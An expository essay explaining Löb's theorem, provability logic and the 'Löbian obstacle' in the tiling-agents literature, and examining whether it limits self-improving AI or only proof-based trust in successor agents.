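# Does the Löbian Obstacle Limit Self-Improvement, or Only Provable Trust in Successors?

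## Proof, soundness and Löb's theorem

The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty for agents that build a successor, or modify themselves, only after proving that the result will serve their goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named it after Martin Löb's 1955 theorem, which prevents such an agent from giving a general proof that a successor with the same axioms will serve its goal. Some writers take this as a limit on self-improving AI, while others hold that it limits only agents that insist on the proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe it as a problem for logical agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion, and they credit Stuart Armstrong with the remark that agents who reason with probabilities do not face it. The dispute conflates three questions: whether a system can become more capable, whether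 it can prove its successor trustworthy, and whether the successor is trustworthy.

Löb's theorem is about arithmetic, but self-reference links it to agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the workshops where the work on the obstacle took shape, later published an introduction to the theorem by Patrick LaVictoire. In the passage that MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes, he explains that the theorem illustrates what happens when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe it reasons about.

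### Theories and their own proofs

A formal theory T consists of axioms in a precise language and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of formulas, and an algorithm can check it because T's axioms and each use of its rules must be recognisable by an algorithm. T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ, in which case φ is a theorem of T. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication, and include a principle of induction, which says that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. The set theory ZF is far stronger and is more than enough for ordinary mathematics.

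T is *consistent* when it does not prove a contradiction. Logicians write the contradiction as ⊥, and any plainly false sentence, such as 0 = 1, can stand for it. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence. T is *sound* when everything it proves is true, which for a theory of arithmetic means true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, because 0 = 1 is false, but a consistent theory can be unsound.

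Gödel showed in 1931 how to express statements about proofs in arithmetic by giving every formula and every proof a code number. The relation "n codes a proof in T of the formula with code m" is then computable, and even weak theories of arithmetic can prove or refute each instance of it. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* state that there is a formula Prf(x, y) such that T proves Prf(n, m) whenever n codes a proof in T of the formula with code m, and proves ¬Prf(n, m) whenever it does not. The sentence □φ abbreviates "there is a number x such that Prf(x, the code of φ)", which means "T proves φ". When more than one theory is under discussion, a subscript names the theory, as in □_PA φ. The sentence □φ contains only the code of φ, not φ itself.

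If φ has a proof, T can verify that proof and so prove □φ. If φ has no proof, T can prove of each number that it does not code a proof of φ, but T may not be able to prove ¬□φ, the claim that no number does.

Three facts about □ carry everything that follows. Logicians call them the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

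D1 holds because T can check the actual proof of φ. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ, followed by a proof of φ and then the line ψ, is a proof of ψ, and T can prove this. D3 is D1 formalized as a theorem of T, and its full proof in PA takes about a dozen pages. D1 means that if φ is a theorem of T, so is □φ, but it does not make φ → □φ a theorem, since a sentence may be true without having a proof.

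The conditions rule out some formulas that seem to express provability equally well. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised one that counts a proof of φ only if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. For a consistent theory, it picks out exactly the same theorems as □. Yet T can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out. The choice of formula therefore matters even when two formulas agree on every sentence, and the theorems below concern theories with a formula that meets D1 to D3. Some theories prove their own consistency, but they fall outside these assumptions.

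### The two theorems

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if T is consistent and its provability formula satisfies D1 to D3, then T does not prove ¬□⊥, the arithmetical sentence that expresses T's consistency. PA and ZF both meet these conditions.

Löb's theorem deals with soundness. The natural way to express it would be a single sentence, "everything T proves is true", but no such sentence exists in T's language. Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent theory of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences. What the language does allow is one sentence for each φ:

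□φ → φ.

These sentences together form T's *soundness schema*. Substituting ⊥ for φ gives □⊥ → ⊥, which is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent. Gödel's theorem therefore already shows that T cannot prove every instance of the schema, but it does not determine which instances T can prove.

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Löb (1955) proved in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* that it does. At the suggestion of the journal's referee, who was Henkin, Löb published a more general result: *if T's provability formula satisfies D1 to D3 and T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ*. The converse is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves ψ → φ for every ψ. T therefore proves an instance □φ → φ of its own soundness schema exactly when it proves φ.

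### The proof

The proof also needs the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) about numbers, one can mechanically construct a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ A(the code of D). Applying the lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then φ" gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then each of the following lines is a theorem of T.

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
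2. L → (□L → φ), one half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 4 by D2 again.
6. □L → □□L, by D3.
7. □L → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, the assumption.
9. □L → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. □L, from line 10 by D1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 don't use the assumption, so they hold for every φ, true or false, and T always proves that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ. The assumption is used only at line 8, where it turns "φ is provable" into φ. Line 9 is the condition to which L is equivalent, so T proves L.

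Again at the referee's suggestion, Löb added that the same reasoning produces a paradox in ordinary language. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A is any sentence. If B is true, then A is true. But that conditional is B itself, so B is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A says. In arithmetic the reasoning gives a theorem instead of a paradox because provability is weaker than truth. With a truth predicate, "A is true" would imply A for every sentence A, but T has the implication from □φ to φ only where it has been assumed or proved.

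Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose T proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥. Then T proves □⊥ → ⊥, so by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥ and is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T does not prove φ, and let T′ be T with ¬φ as an extra axiom. T′ is consistent, since a contradiction in it would give a proof of φ in T. If T proved □φ → φ, then T′ would prove ¬□φ, the statement that T does not prove φ. T′ also proves that this statement is equivalent to its own consistency, because the argument is simple enough to formalize in T′. T′ would therefore prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem, so T does not prove □φ → φ.

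The second incompleteness theorem also shows that a consistent theory can be unsound. Suppose PA is consistent, and let T be PA plus the axiom □_PA ⊥, which means "PA is inconsistent". T is consistent because, by the theorem, PA does not prove the negation of this axiom. T is unsound because the axiom is false. T also proves its own inconsistency, since any proof of a contradiction in PA is also a proof in T.

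### What T can and cannot prove about its proofs

For each number n and sentence φ, T proves the sentence Prf(n, φ) → φ, meaning "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code a proof of φ, then T proves φ and therefore the conditional. If it does not, T proves ¬Prf(n, φ), which also implies the conditional.

Unless T already proves φ, it does not prove the sentence "for all n, if n codes a proof of φ, then φ", which is logically equivalent to □φ → φ. The infinitely many separate theorems, one for each n, do not add up to a single theorem about all the cases, since a proof is finite and cannot go through them one by one. T proves the conclusion of any particular proof in T, but it cannot prove in advance that every such proof has a true conclusion.

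Goodstein's theorem is a more mathematical example. It states that certain sequences of whole numbers, which grow enormously at first, all eventually reach zero. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by means that go beyond PA, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA also fails to prove "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds". That conditional is true, and it claims very little about PA's trustworthiness, since it covers only one sentence, which is itself true. PA does prove "if PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it already proves that 2 + 2 = 4. The same holds for every conditional of this form that PA proves, so an agent that wanted to rely on proofs it had not yet seen would need the ones PA does not prove.

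T also proves a formalised version of Löb's theorem about its own provability, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* derives this from the same three conditions. Any attempt to reason around the limit from inside T is therefore subject to the same limit.

### What the theorem leaves open

None of this is evidence that T is unsound. PA's theorems are all true of the natural numbers, because its axioms are true and its rules lead from truths only to truths. This argument cannot be stated in PA, whose language has no truth predicate. In ZF, however, one can define truth for the sentences of arithmetic and show, by induction on the length of proofs, that PA proves only true ones. ZF therefore proves □_PA φ → φ for every arithmetical sentence φ. A theory can in this way prove a weaker theory sound, but proving its own soundness this way requires a stronger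 theory.

A proof of T's soundness inside T would not reassure anyone who doubted T, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. Gödel argued in a 1951 lecture that someone who sees with certainty that a set of axioms is correct also sees that they are consistent, and so knows a mathematical fact that the axioms do not prove. That person can add the consistency statement as a new axiom, but the new theory cannot prove its own consistency either, and the process can continue through an infinite series of increasingly strong theories.

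*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, builds on this gap between what one can prove in a logic and what one may believe about it. It argues that anyone who acts on conclusions derived in a logic must already believe, from outside the logic, that it is sound, and that this belief extends to other reasoners' proofs. This seems right as a description of human mathematicians. The essay also claims that this argument dissolves the obstacle, but that depends on whether an agent's decision rule gives any weight to a belief the agent cannot prove.

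### Stronger theories and incomparable ones

So far T has reasoned about T. The agents in the literature also reason about successors with *more* axioms, and that case follows in a few steps. Let U be a theory that contains T, so that every theorem of T is a theorem of U, and suppose that T can verify this: T ⊢ □_T φ → □_U φ for every φ. The condition is easy to meet when U consists of T's axioms and some additional ones, because a proof in T is then already a proof in U. Now suppose that T proves U's soundness schema, □_U φ → φ for every φ. Chaining the two conditionals gives

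T ⊢ □_T φ → φ for every φ,

which is T's own soundness schema. Putting ⊥ for φ and applying Löb's theorem gives T ⊢ ⊥. *So T cannot prove U's soundness schema unless T is inconsistent.* The result also holds sentence by sentence: T proves □_U φ → φ only for those φ that T already proves. The case U = T is Löb's theorem again.

The argument starts from the assumption that one theory contains the other, so it does not apply when each proves something the other does not. The classic example is Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proof for PA, published in 1936. It extends induction from the natural numbers to infinite ordinal numbers up to ε₀, the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, where ω is the first infinite ordinal. In outline, Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each proof in PA and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Induction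 up to ε₀ rules out an endless descent of this kind, so PA has no proof of a contradiction.

A weak base theory, with ordinary induction only for simple, mechanically checkable properties, is enough for the rest of the argument once one adds induction up to ε₀ for properties of the same sort. The resulting theory, G, proves PA's consistency. Since PA does not prove its own consistency, by Gödel's theorem, it does not prove the added principle either. But PA allows ordinary induction for properties of any complexity and proves theorems that G does not. Neither theory proves everything the other does, and G's proof of PA's consistency does not contradict Löb's theorem.

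G guarantees only part of the schema, however. Consistency is the single instance ¬□_PA ⊥, and it implies the instances for sentences of the form "every number n has property P", where P is mechanically checkable. If PA proved such a sentence and it were false, some number would be a counterexample, and PA would prove this by computation, making PA inconsistent. Consistency does not guarantee the instances for more complex sentences. For example, the theory with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but proves a false sentence.

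G proves that PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove that G is consistent. Suppose it could. PA can verify G's proof that PA is consistent. PA can also prove that if PA were inconsistent, G would prove the contradiction and so be inconsistent itself. PA could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So two theories cannot prove each other's consistency, even when neither contains the other.

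## Why a proof-based agent cannot approve an equal successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff apply these limits to agents that take an action only after proving, in their own formal theory, that it meets a fixed standard. Building another agent is also an action, so the same rule covers it. To build a successor that uses the same theory, an agent therefore needs the general proof that Löb's theorem rules out.

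### The rule of action

In the simplest version of the model the world is deterministic and the agent has a complete description of it, which leaves room for doubt only about proofs. The agent has a finite list of possible actions and a goal G, a statement about the world that will turn out true or false. It does not look for the best action, only for one that provably meets the standard. Write Safe(b) for the sentence "if the agent does b, then either G comes true or nothing of consequence changes". An agent with theory T follows the rule

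*do b only if T ⊢ Safe(b).*

An agent that finds no proof does nothing, which the model counts as harmless.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, concede that no one expects a real machine to reason about the physical world in this way, but they add that source code is a natural subject for formal logic. They think a self-improving system that needs very high confidence in some property of its next version's code will probably use formal proof.

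The model treats self-modification like any other case of building a successor, except that this successor runs on the same hardware and replaces the original agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want their agents to treat their own machinery as part of the world, partly because banning certain internal changes would achieve little if the agent could build an external device with the same effect. They number the agents downwards, so the parent A1, with theory T₁, builds the successor A0, with theory T₀.

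### Two registers

In one example, two registers can each hold a number, and the goal is for the numbers to sum to 8 and multiply to 12. The score is 20 for reaching the goal, 0 for leaving the registers untouched, and −1000 for any other contents.

A1 can do this without help. It tries a few pairs, finds 2 and 6, and proves by calculation that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. It then proves in T₁ that writing 2 and 6 is safe, so it may write them.

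Suppose instead that A1 considers building A0 to do the job. A0 follows the same rule of action, with T₀ as its theory and no limit on proof length. A1 would like to argue as follows.

1. For every pair of numbers, A0 writes the pair only if T₀ proves that writing it is safe.
2. If A0 writes nothing, the registers stay as they are.
3. For every pair, if T₀ proves that writing it is safe, then writing it is safe.
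4. So whatever A0 does, the registers end up correct or untouched, and building A0 is safe.

A1 can prove lines 1 and 2 by reading A0's program, and line 4 follows from the lines above it. Line 3 goes from "A0 proved that the act achieves the goal" to "the act achieves the goal", and each case of this step is an instance of T₀'s soundness schema.

Suppose both agents use the same theory T. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)" only when T already proves Safe(b). So A1 could establish line 3 only if it had already proved that every act open to A0 was safe, including writing 1 and 7.

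If A0 wrote the wrong pair, 1 and 7, T would have to prove that doing so gives the right sum and product or changes nothing. But T could also prove, by stepping through A0's program, that A0 does write 1 and 7, and by calculation that 1 × 7 = 7. T would then be inconsistent. A1 can follow this reasoning and prove that if A0 makes a harmful mistake, T is inconsistent. It cannot go on to conclude that A0 is safe, because T does not prove its own consistency. Someone who believes that T is consistent can see that building A0 is safe, but A1's rule lets it act only on what T proves.

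A different A0 would avoid this difficulty. If it checked the two numbers' sum and product before writing them, A1 could see from the program that only a correct pair would pass. This works because a short calculation shows whether a pair is correct. Few goals have such a test, and without one the successor in this model must rely on proof.

The obstacle also arises without an all-or-nothing goal. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, an agent departs from its default action only if it has a proof that another action has at least as much expected utility. A parent is considering an action that would install a successor of the same design. Fallenstein and Soares assume the parent can prove that the action installs the successor and that the successor's default is at least as good as the parent's own. The parent can also tell from the successor's code that the successor will either take its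 default or have a proof that its choice is at least as good. But to conclude that the choice *is* at least as good, the parent again needs the soundness schema for the successor's theory. If both use the same theory, Löb's theorem allows this only where the parent can already prove that every possible choice is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst policy available.

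A theory can have its own soundness schema among its axioms, since the diagonal lemma allows an axiom to refer to the theory that contains it. But such a theory is inconsistent, so an agent that used it could prove Safe(b) for any b, and could write 1 and 7 on the basis of a valid proof.

### Why the parent may not simply look ahead

A1 can also approve A0 by running A0's program in advance, seeing that it writes 2 and 6, and checking the proof on which A0 relies. T then proves that writing 2 and 6 is safe, so for this one act, "if T proves that it is safe, then it is safe" is a theorem of T. T also proves that A0 does nothing else. A1 may therefore build A0, even though both use the same theory.

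By that point, however, A1 has solved the problem and could write the numbers itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that a parent judge its successor without predicting the successor's particular actions. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that authors cannot work out in detail what characters much smarter than themselves would do. Similarly, a programmer who could foresee each of a chess program's moves would play as well as the program. People nevertheless build chess programs that beat them, and they have good general reasons to expect strong moves from those programs.

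In the formal model, the principle allows the parent's proof to refer to the successor's actions only in general terms, as in "for every action b, if A0 does b, then …". A1 may verify that A0 acts only when A0 has a valid proof of safety, but A1 may not simulate A0 to find out which proof that will be. This general form requires the soundness schema, because a proof about every action A0 might take has to cover proofs that A1 has never seen.

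In the register example the principle is simply assumed, because A1 could run so small a program itself. The principle has a stronger basis when the parent has a real reason to build a successor. The successor may be faster, or may act later on information the parent doesn't have. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares describe the aim as an agent reasoning reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent than it is. A parent that had to foresee every action of such a version would gain very little by building it.

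Much of the literature is about which properties survive a long series of such approvals. *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description on the Alignment Forum, says that a set of a design's properties tiles if its presence in both predecessor and successor guarantees that no self-modification will change those properties. The proof-based rule fails this test because it stops A1 from building a copy of itself, A0, even though A1 finds no proof that A0 is unsafe and can identify no harmful act that A0 would take.

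### Trusting one theorem and trusting all of them

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) restates the difficulty for a simpler case in which the second machine never acts. A machine M may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. M builds an assistant that reasons in the same system S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M can infer that S proves A, but not that A is true. M therefore has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

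The same problem can arise with M's own proofs. A short argument may show that a proof of A exists, and even supply a program that would print it, while the proof itself is too long for any machine to write out. M can then prove that it would be able to prove A given enough time, but it still isn't allowed to act.

Weaver points out that a small change in the rule deals with both cases: whenever A permits an action, "S proves A" permits it too. S then need not prove any instance of its soundness schema, because the rule itself licenses the step from proof to action. Weaver also says that this helps less when a parent builds a successor that will act on its own. In the assistant's case, M only has to decide whether to act on one theorem it has been given, whereas a parent must affirm in advance every judgement its successor might ever make.

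### A chain that has to end

Löb's theorem does not stop A1 from approving a successor with a weaker theory. ZF proves that PA is sound for arithmetical sentences, so an agent that reasons in ZF can approve one that reasons in PA, as long as the goal is a statement of arithmetic. To allow more such steps, one can start with a theory at the top of a longer chain, in which each theory proves that the next is sound for arithmetical sentences.

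Let T+1 be T plus the axiom "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)" for each formula φ(n) about a number n. These axioms include T's soundness schema and are somewhat stronger, since each covers infinitely many sentences at once. T+2 is T+1 plus the corresponding axioms about proofs in T+1, and so on. An agent with T+2 can approve a successor with T+1, which can approve one with T.

Fallenstein and Soares start such a series from ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. An agent whose theory lies seven layers above ZFC can rewrite itself seven times. The last version reasons in ZFC and cannot use the same argument to justify another rewrite. It may still approve a successor with a weaker theory, such as PA, but never one with ZFC. Fallenstein and Soares do not consider this a satisfactory solution.

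The countdown still ends if the agent starts with infinitely many layers. Let T+ω contain the axioms of T+n for every finite n. It proves that each T+n is sound because it also contains T+(n+1). An agent with T+ω can therefore approve a successor with T+1,000 or any other finite number of layers. But it must choose one, and from then on the number of steps left is finite and falls by at least one with each successor. Starting at T+(ω+1) adds one step, from T+(ω+1) to T+ω. Starting at T+(ω+ω) allows a successor with T+(ω+1,000), then a thousand more steps down to T+ω, and then another choice of any finite number.

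The same happens however high the chain starts. An agent with T+α, where α is an ordinal that arithmetic has a suitable notation for, can approve a successor with T+β only if β is smaller than α. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the first agent can make the chain longer than any given number, but not infinite.

### What the weaker theories lose

Each step down the chain also loses theorems, some of them from ordinary mathematics. Goodstein's theorem, for example, is not provable in PA. It holds because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, which is also why the chain ends.

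A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The result is written in powers of 3, and the next step replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1. The base goes up by one at each step. Starting from 4, which is 2², the first step gives 3³ − 1 = 26, and the sequence continues 41, 60, 83. It eventually reaches 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

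The proof replaces the base in each term by ω, so 4 becomes ω^ω. The next term, 26, is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, and it becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2. The two terms after that, 41 and 60, become ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 and ω²·2 + ω·2. Raising the base leaves the ordinal unchanged, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. Since ordinals cannot decrease forever, the sequence must stop, and it stops only at 0.

The ordinals in these proofs all lie below ε₀, the limit Gentzen needed to prove PA consistent. Goodstein knew of the connection. According to *Goodstein revisited* (2014), his paper was originally called "A note on Gentzen's theorem", and he could easily have derived an unprovability result for PA from what he had. *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) remarks that he put little emphasis on having found a number-theoretic equivalent of Gentzen's result.

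PA can prove each instance of Goodstein's theorem, but not the theorem itself. For any particular starting number, the ordinals stay below a fixed tower of ωs, and PA can prove that no descent below that tower goes on forever. PA can even prove "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n ends", but it cannot conclude from this "for every n, the sequence from n ends". PA+1 has an axiom for exactly this step, so it proves Goodstein's theorem.

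Weaver shows that no consistent system of the kind considered here can always go from proving that it proves every instance of a statement to proving the general statement. Let S be such a system, and take the statement "g is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that, for every number g, it proves this statement about g. If g does not code such a proof, S can verify that by calculation. If g does, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including this statement. If S could then conclude that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, it would have proved its own consistency.

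The loss can change what an agent is allowed to do. Suppose an action starts a program that halts on every input only because Goodstein's theorem is true. An agent with PA+1 can prove that the program always halts, and may start it. Its successor with PA cannot prove this, and so must not start the program.

How much this matters depends on where the chain starts. A chain that ends at ZFC still has more than enough mathematics for engineering, so the lost theorems would rarely make a difference to the agent. A weaker theory also doesn't make the successor worse at its work. The successor may run faster than its parent and find proofs the parent would never have found, so its capability can grow while the set of sentences it could prove in principle shrinks. The end of the chain is a more serious problem, because the last agent may still see how to improve its own design but be unable to approve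 a version that keeps its theory.

### Three repairs that fail

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider three changes that fail for reasons connected with Löb's theorem, though each seems like it should let a parent approve an equal successor indefinitely.

The argument failed at line 3 because a proof of safety did not guarantee safety. The agents can instead use a standard that a proof does guarantee. We can define Approved(b) to mean "either Safe(b), or T proves Approved(b)". The diagonal lemma allows this self-reference. The parent knows that its successor acts only when T proves Approved(b), and Approved(b) then follows from the definition.

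Nothing forces the chain of references to end in a proof of Safe(b). For every action b, the definition alone lets T prove "if T proves Approved(b), then Approved(b)". By Löb's theorem, T then proves Approved(b) for every b. Approved(b) is closely related to the sentence in Henkin's question. Agents that use this standard can approve successors without limit, but they can approve writing 1 and 7 just as easily.

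**An upward tower of theories.** Since no theory may contain its own soundness schema, each theory in an infinite sequence could instead contain the next one's. U₀ would consist of T and the soundness schema of U₁, U₁ of T and the soundness schema of U₂, and so on. An agent with U₀ could approve a successor with U₁, and the sequence would never run out.

But the theories in the tower differ only in their indices, so U₀ can prove that any proof of a contradiction in U₀ becomes one in U₁ when every index is raised by one. U₀ also proves that U₁ is consistent, because that is an instance of U₁'s soundness schema. U₀ therefore proves its own consistency, and so it is inconsistent.

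Löb's theorem gives the same result without any renumbering. Let X be the sentence "every theory in the tower is inconsistent", and suppose that T proves X. Every Uₙ contains T, so every Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But Uₙ also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Uₙ is itself inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves "if T proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, T proves X. The supposition is therefore true, and every theory in the tower is inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff later avoid this inconsistency by attaching to each soundness axiom a condition that blocks the renumbering.

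**Proofs about proofs, to any depth.** Weaver's change to the rule, which lets "T proves A" permit whatever A permits, suggests a more permissive rule. An agent might act if T proves Safe(b), or proves that T proves Safe(b), and so on to any finite depth. As a single formula, the condition is that Safe(b) is provable at depth k *for some number k*.

A parent that inspects a successor with this rule learns that T proves "for some k, Safe(b) is provable at depth k". To meet its own standard, the parent needs a depth at which Safe(b) is provable. T may prove that such a k exists without proving this for any particular number, and the parent can rule that out only by assuming that T's theorems are true. The parent therefore still has to infer that a statement is true because T proves it, which the added depth was supposed to make unnecessary.

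Weaver gives a smaller version of the same problem, which he credits to Cameron Freer. Suppose that M proves "A, or S proves A". M ought to act in either case, because if S proves A, then A is true. But M cannot in general derive A from this sentence, or "S proves A", or "S proves that S proves A", and so on, so even the generous rule does not permit the action.

He also rejects the idea of deleting every "S proves that" from a sentence and taking the sentence to permit whatever remains. PA proves the true sentence "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves that 0 = 1". Deleting "PA proves that" turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

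## The argument that self-improvement must stop

A proof-based agent cannot approve a copy of itself, and a chain of successors with weaker and weaker theories eventually ends. These results might suggest that any machine can improve itself only so far. The argument runs as follows.

1. A self-improving system changes itself only when it can prove that the change is good.
2. The improved version reasons with axioms at least as strong as the old version's.
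3. To prove the change good, the system must prove the soundness schema of the improved version's theory.
4. By Löb's theorem, no consistent system can prove that schema.
5. So self-improvement stops after finitely many steps.

Only premise 4 is a theorem. Premise 3 is true of some agents and false of others, and premises 1 and 2 are design decisions.

### The premises

Premise 4 restates the earlier result that a consistent theory T with enough arithmetic to describe proofs cannot prove the soundness schema of any theory that it can verify to contain T. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, proposes to do without infinite sets. Starting from the physical estimate that the universe can hold no more than 10¹²⁰ bits of information, he offers a theory for reasoning about such a universe that is both consistent and complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every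 sentence in its language. A finite world allows this in principle, because one could settle any question about it by checking every case. No agent could check that many cases, though, and most of the shortcuts that mathematicians use are theorems about all numbers, proved in theories to which Löb's theorem applies.

Premise 3 holds when the improved version acts on its own proofs and the old version has to judge it without foreseeing those actions. The premise fails if the old version can check each output before anything depends on it, as with the pairs of numbers in the register example. It can also fail if the new version provably does what the old one did, only faster.

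Premise 2 is an assumption about what improvement involves, and a successor with weaker axioms can still do its job better than its parent did. The premise also doesn't fit the conclusion. If every successor's theory must be at least as strong as its parent's, the agent cannot approve even one successor by general proof, so improvement never starts. The finite number of steps comes from the descending chain of weaker theories, which a designer can make as long as they like.

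The argument depends mostly on premise 1. It doesn't apply to a system that accepts changes on other grounds, such as test results. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the online post that announced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, defends the premise on safety grounds. It argues that a self-modifying system should not run a separate risk of catastrophe with every change, and that statistical tests are a poor guard against a change that could damage the way the system represents its goals. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk. The post claims only that something like proof may suit certain kinds of change at certain stages of development.

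The premise must also distinguish an agent changing itself from an agent using its memory. In the discussion below the post, one commenter objected that any agent that takes in information about the world is constantly modifying itself. If the rule covered every such change, an agent would have to vouch for its whole future before it could learn even a simple fact, such as the weather. Another commenter gave the example of the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program written on its tape although its table of instructions never changes. A machine can therefore keep its basic instructions fixed and still acquire any skill that a program can have.

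### Better performance with the same axioms

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, counts several things as improvement: solving the same problems faster or with less memory, making fewer errors, finding closer approximations, and, for general-purpose software, becoming more intelligent. He reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that also gets better at improving itself, and he does not mention axioms in either definition.

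An agent can keep its theory T and still improve without end. Let P be a program that, given any sentence, runs for a finite time and either prints a proof of it in T or stops without one. If T is consistent, P must miss some theorems of T. Otherwise it would determine for every sentence whether T proves it, and no program can do that for a consistent theory that contains arithmetic. The agent can find a theorem that P misses by listing the proofs in T until it reaches one whose conclusion P fails to prove. It then adds this proof to P. The new program proves everything that P proved and one more theorem. It must also miss some theorems, so the agent can repeat the procedure forever.

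T can even prove that each step is an improvement in this sense. The proof has to show that the new program prints only valid proofs, repeats all of P's successes, and succeeds on one sentence where P gave up. The first two follow from reading the program and the last from running both versions. None of this requires that T's theorems be true, so Löb's theorem doesn't interfere. A better search method would gain far more at each step than adding one proof at a time, but the example is enough to show that Löb's theorem sets no upper limit on performance.

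The set of sentences that T can prove stays fixed. An agent that reasons in PA will never prove Goodstein's theorem, however fast it becomes. It can still search for proofs in stronger theories such as ZF, print a ZF proof of Goodstein's theorem, and prove in PA that the proof is valid. But it can't conclude in PA that every Goodstein sequence terminates.

The proof-based rule can block even improvements that leave the axioms unchanged. Suppose the agent wants to install a better search program and keep acting on proofs in T. The new version counts as a successor with the same theory, so the agent may not make the change under the standard Safe(b). Fallenstein and Soares describe this kind of failure when they write that a naive approach can leave an agent unable to justify "even obviously safe rewrites".

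Under a more lenient, comparative standard, the agent could ask whether the new version does at least as well as the old version would have done if left running. When the new code gives the same outputs in fewer steps, as when one sorting method replaces another, T can prove this by ordinary reasoning about programs. If acting sooner does no harm, the agent may install the new code. But if the new version would act on proofs that the old one would never have found, the agent has to show that these additional acts are good, and for that it needs the schema again.

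An unimproved agent keeps finding new proofs and acting on them one at a time, without having to approve its own future conduct in advance. The obstacle arises only because the rule requires approval for replacing an agent but not for letting it continue. A designer can narrow this gap by keeping a small proof checker fixed and letting the proof search change freely, since the checker will reject an invalid proof wherever it came from.

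### Stronger axioms

If improvement means being able to prove more sentences, the system needs stronger axioms, and Löb's theorem applies in full. T cannot prove that a stronger theory's theorems are true, and it often gives no way to distinguish a good addition from a bad one. An agent with PA could add either "PA is consistent" or its negation as an axiom without contradiction, and no proof in PA settles which to choose. The agent needs a reason from outside PA, such as a designer's judgement.

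Some axioms can be added with a guarantee. ZF can prove that every arithmetical sentence provable in ZFC is also provable in ZF. An agent that uses ZF for goals about numbers can therefore adopt the axiom of choice and know that this will not lead it to accept any arithmetical sentence that ZF could not already prove. The guarantee is relative, because the agent still cannot prove that ZF's theorems are all true. It holds only because the axiom of choice yields no new theorems of arithmetic. An axiom that did yield some would be more useful but would lack the guarantee.

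Stronger axioms and greater capability are easy to confuse because both let a system prove things it could not prove before. But a program that uses ZFC with an inefficient search may prove less in a year than one that uses PA with a good search.

### Goals that provably survive

The third meaning of improvement is an increase in capability with a proof that it preserves the system's goals. Yampolskiy asks whether some parts of a self-improving system, such as its encoded goals and its verification module, must stay the same across generations, as some stretches of DNA do across related species. Ideally, he writes, one could prove that the algorithm keeps its original goals. He adds that a proof of correctness applies only to particular source code, so the system would need a new proof after each change, though he suspects that slightly modified code is easier to prove correct than an entirely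 new program.

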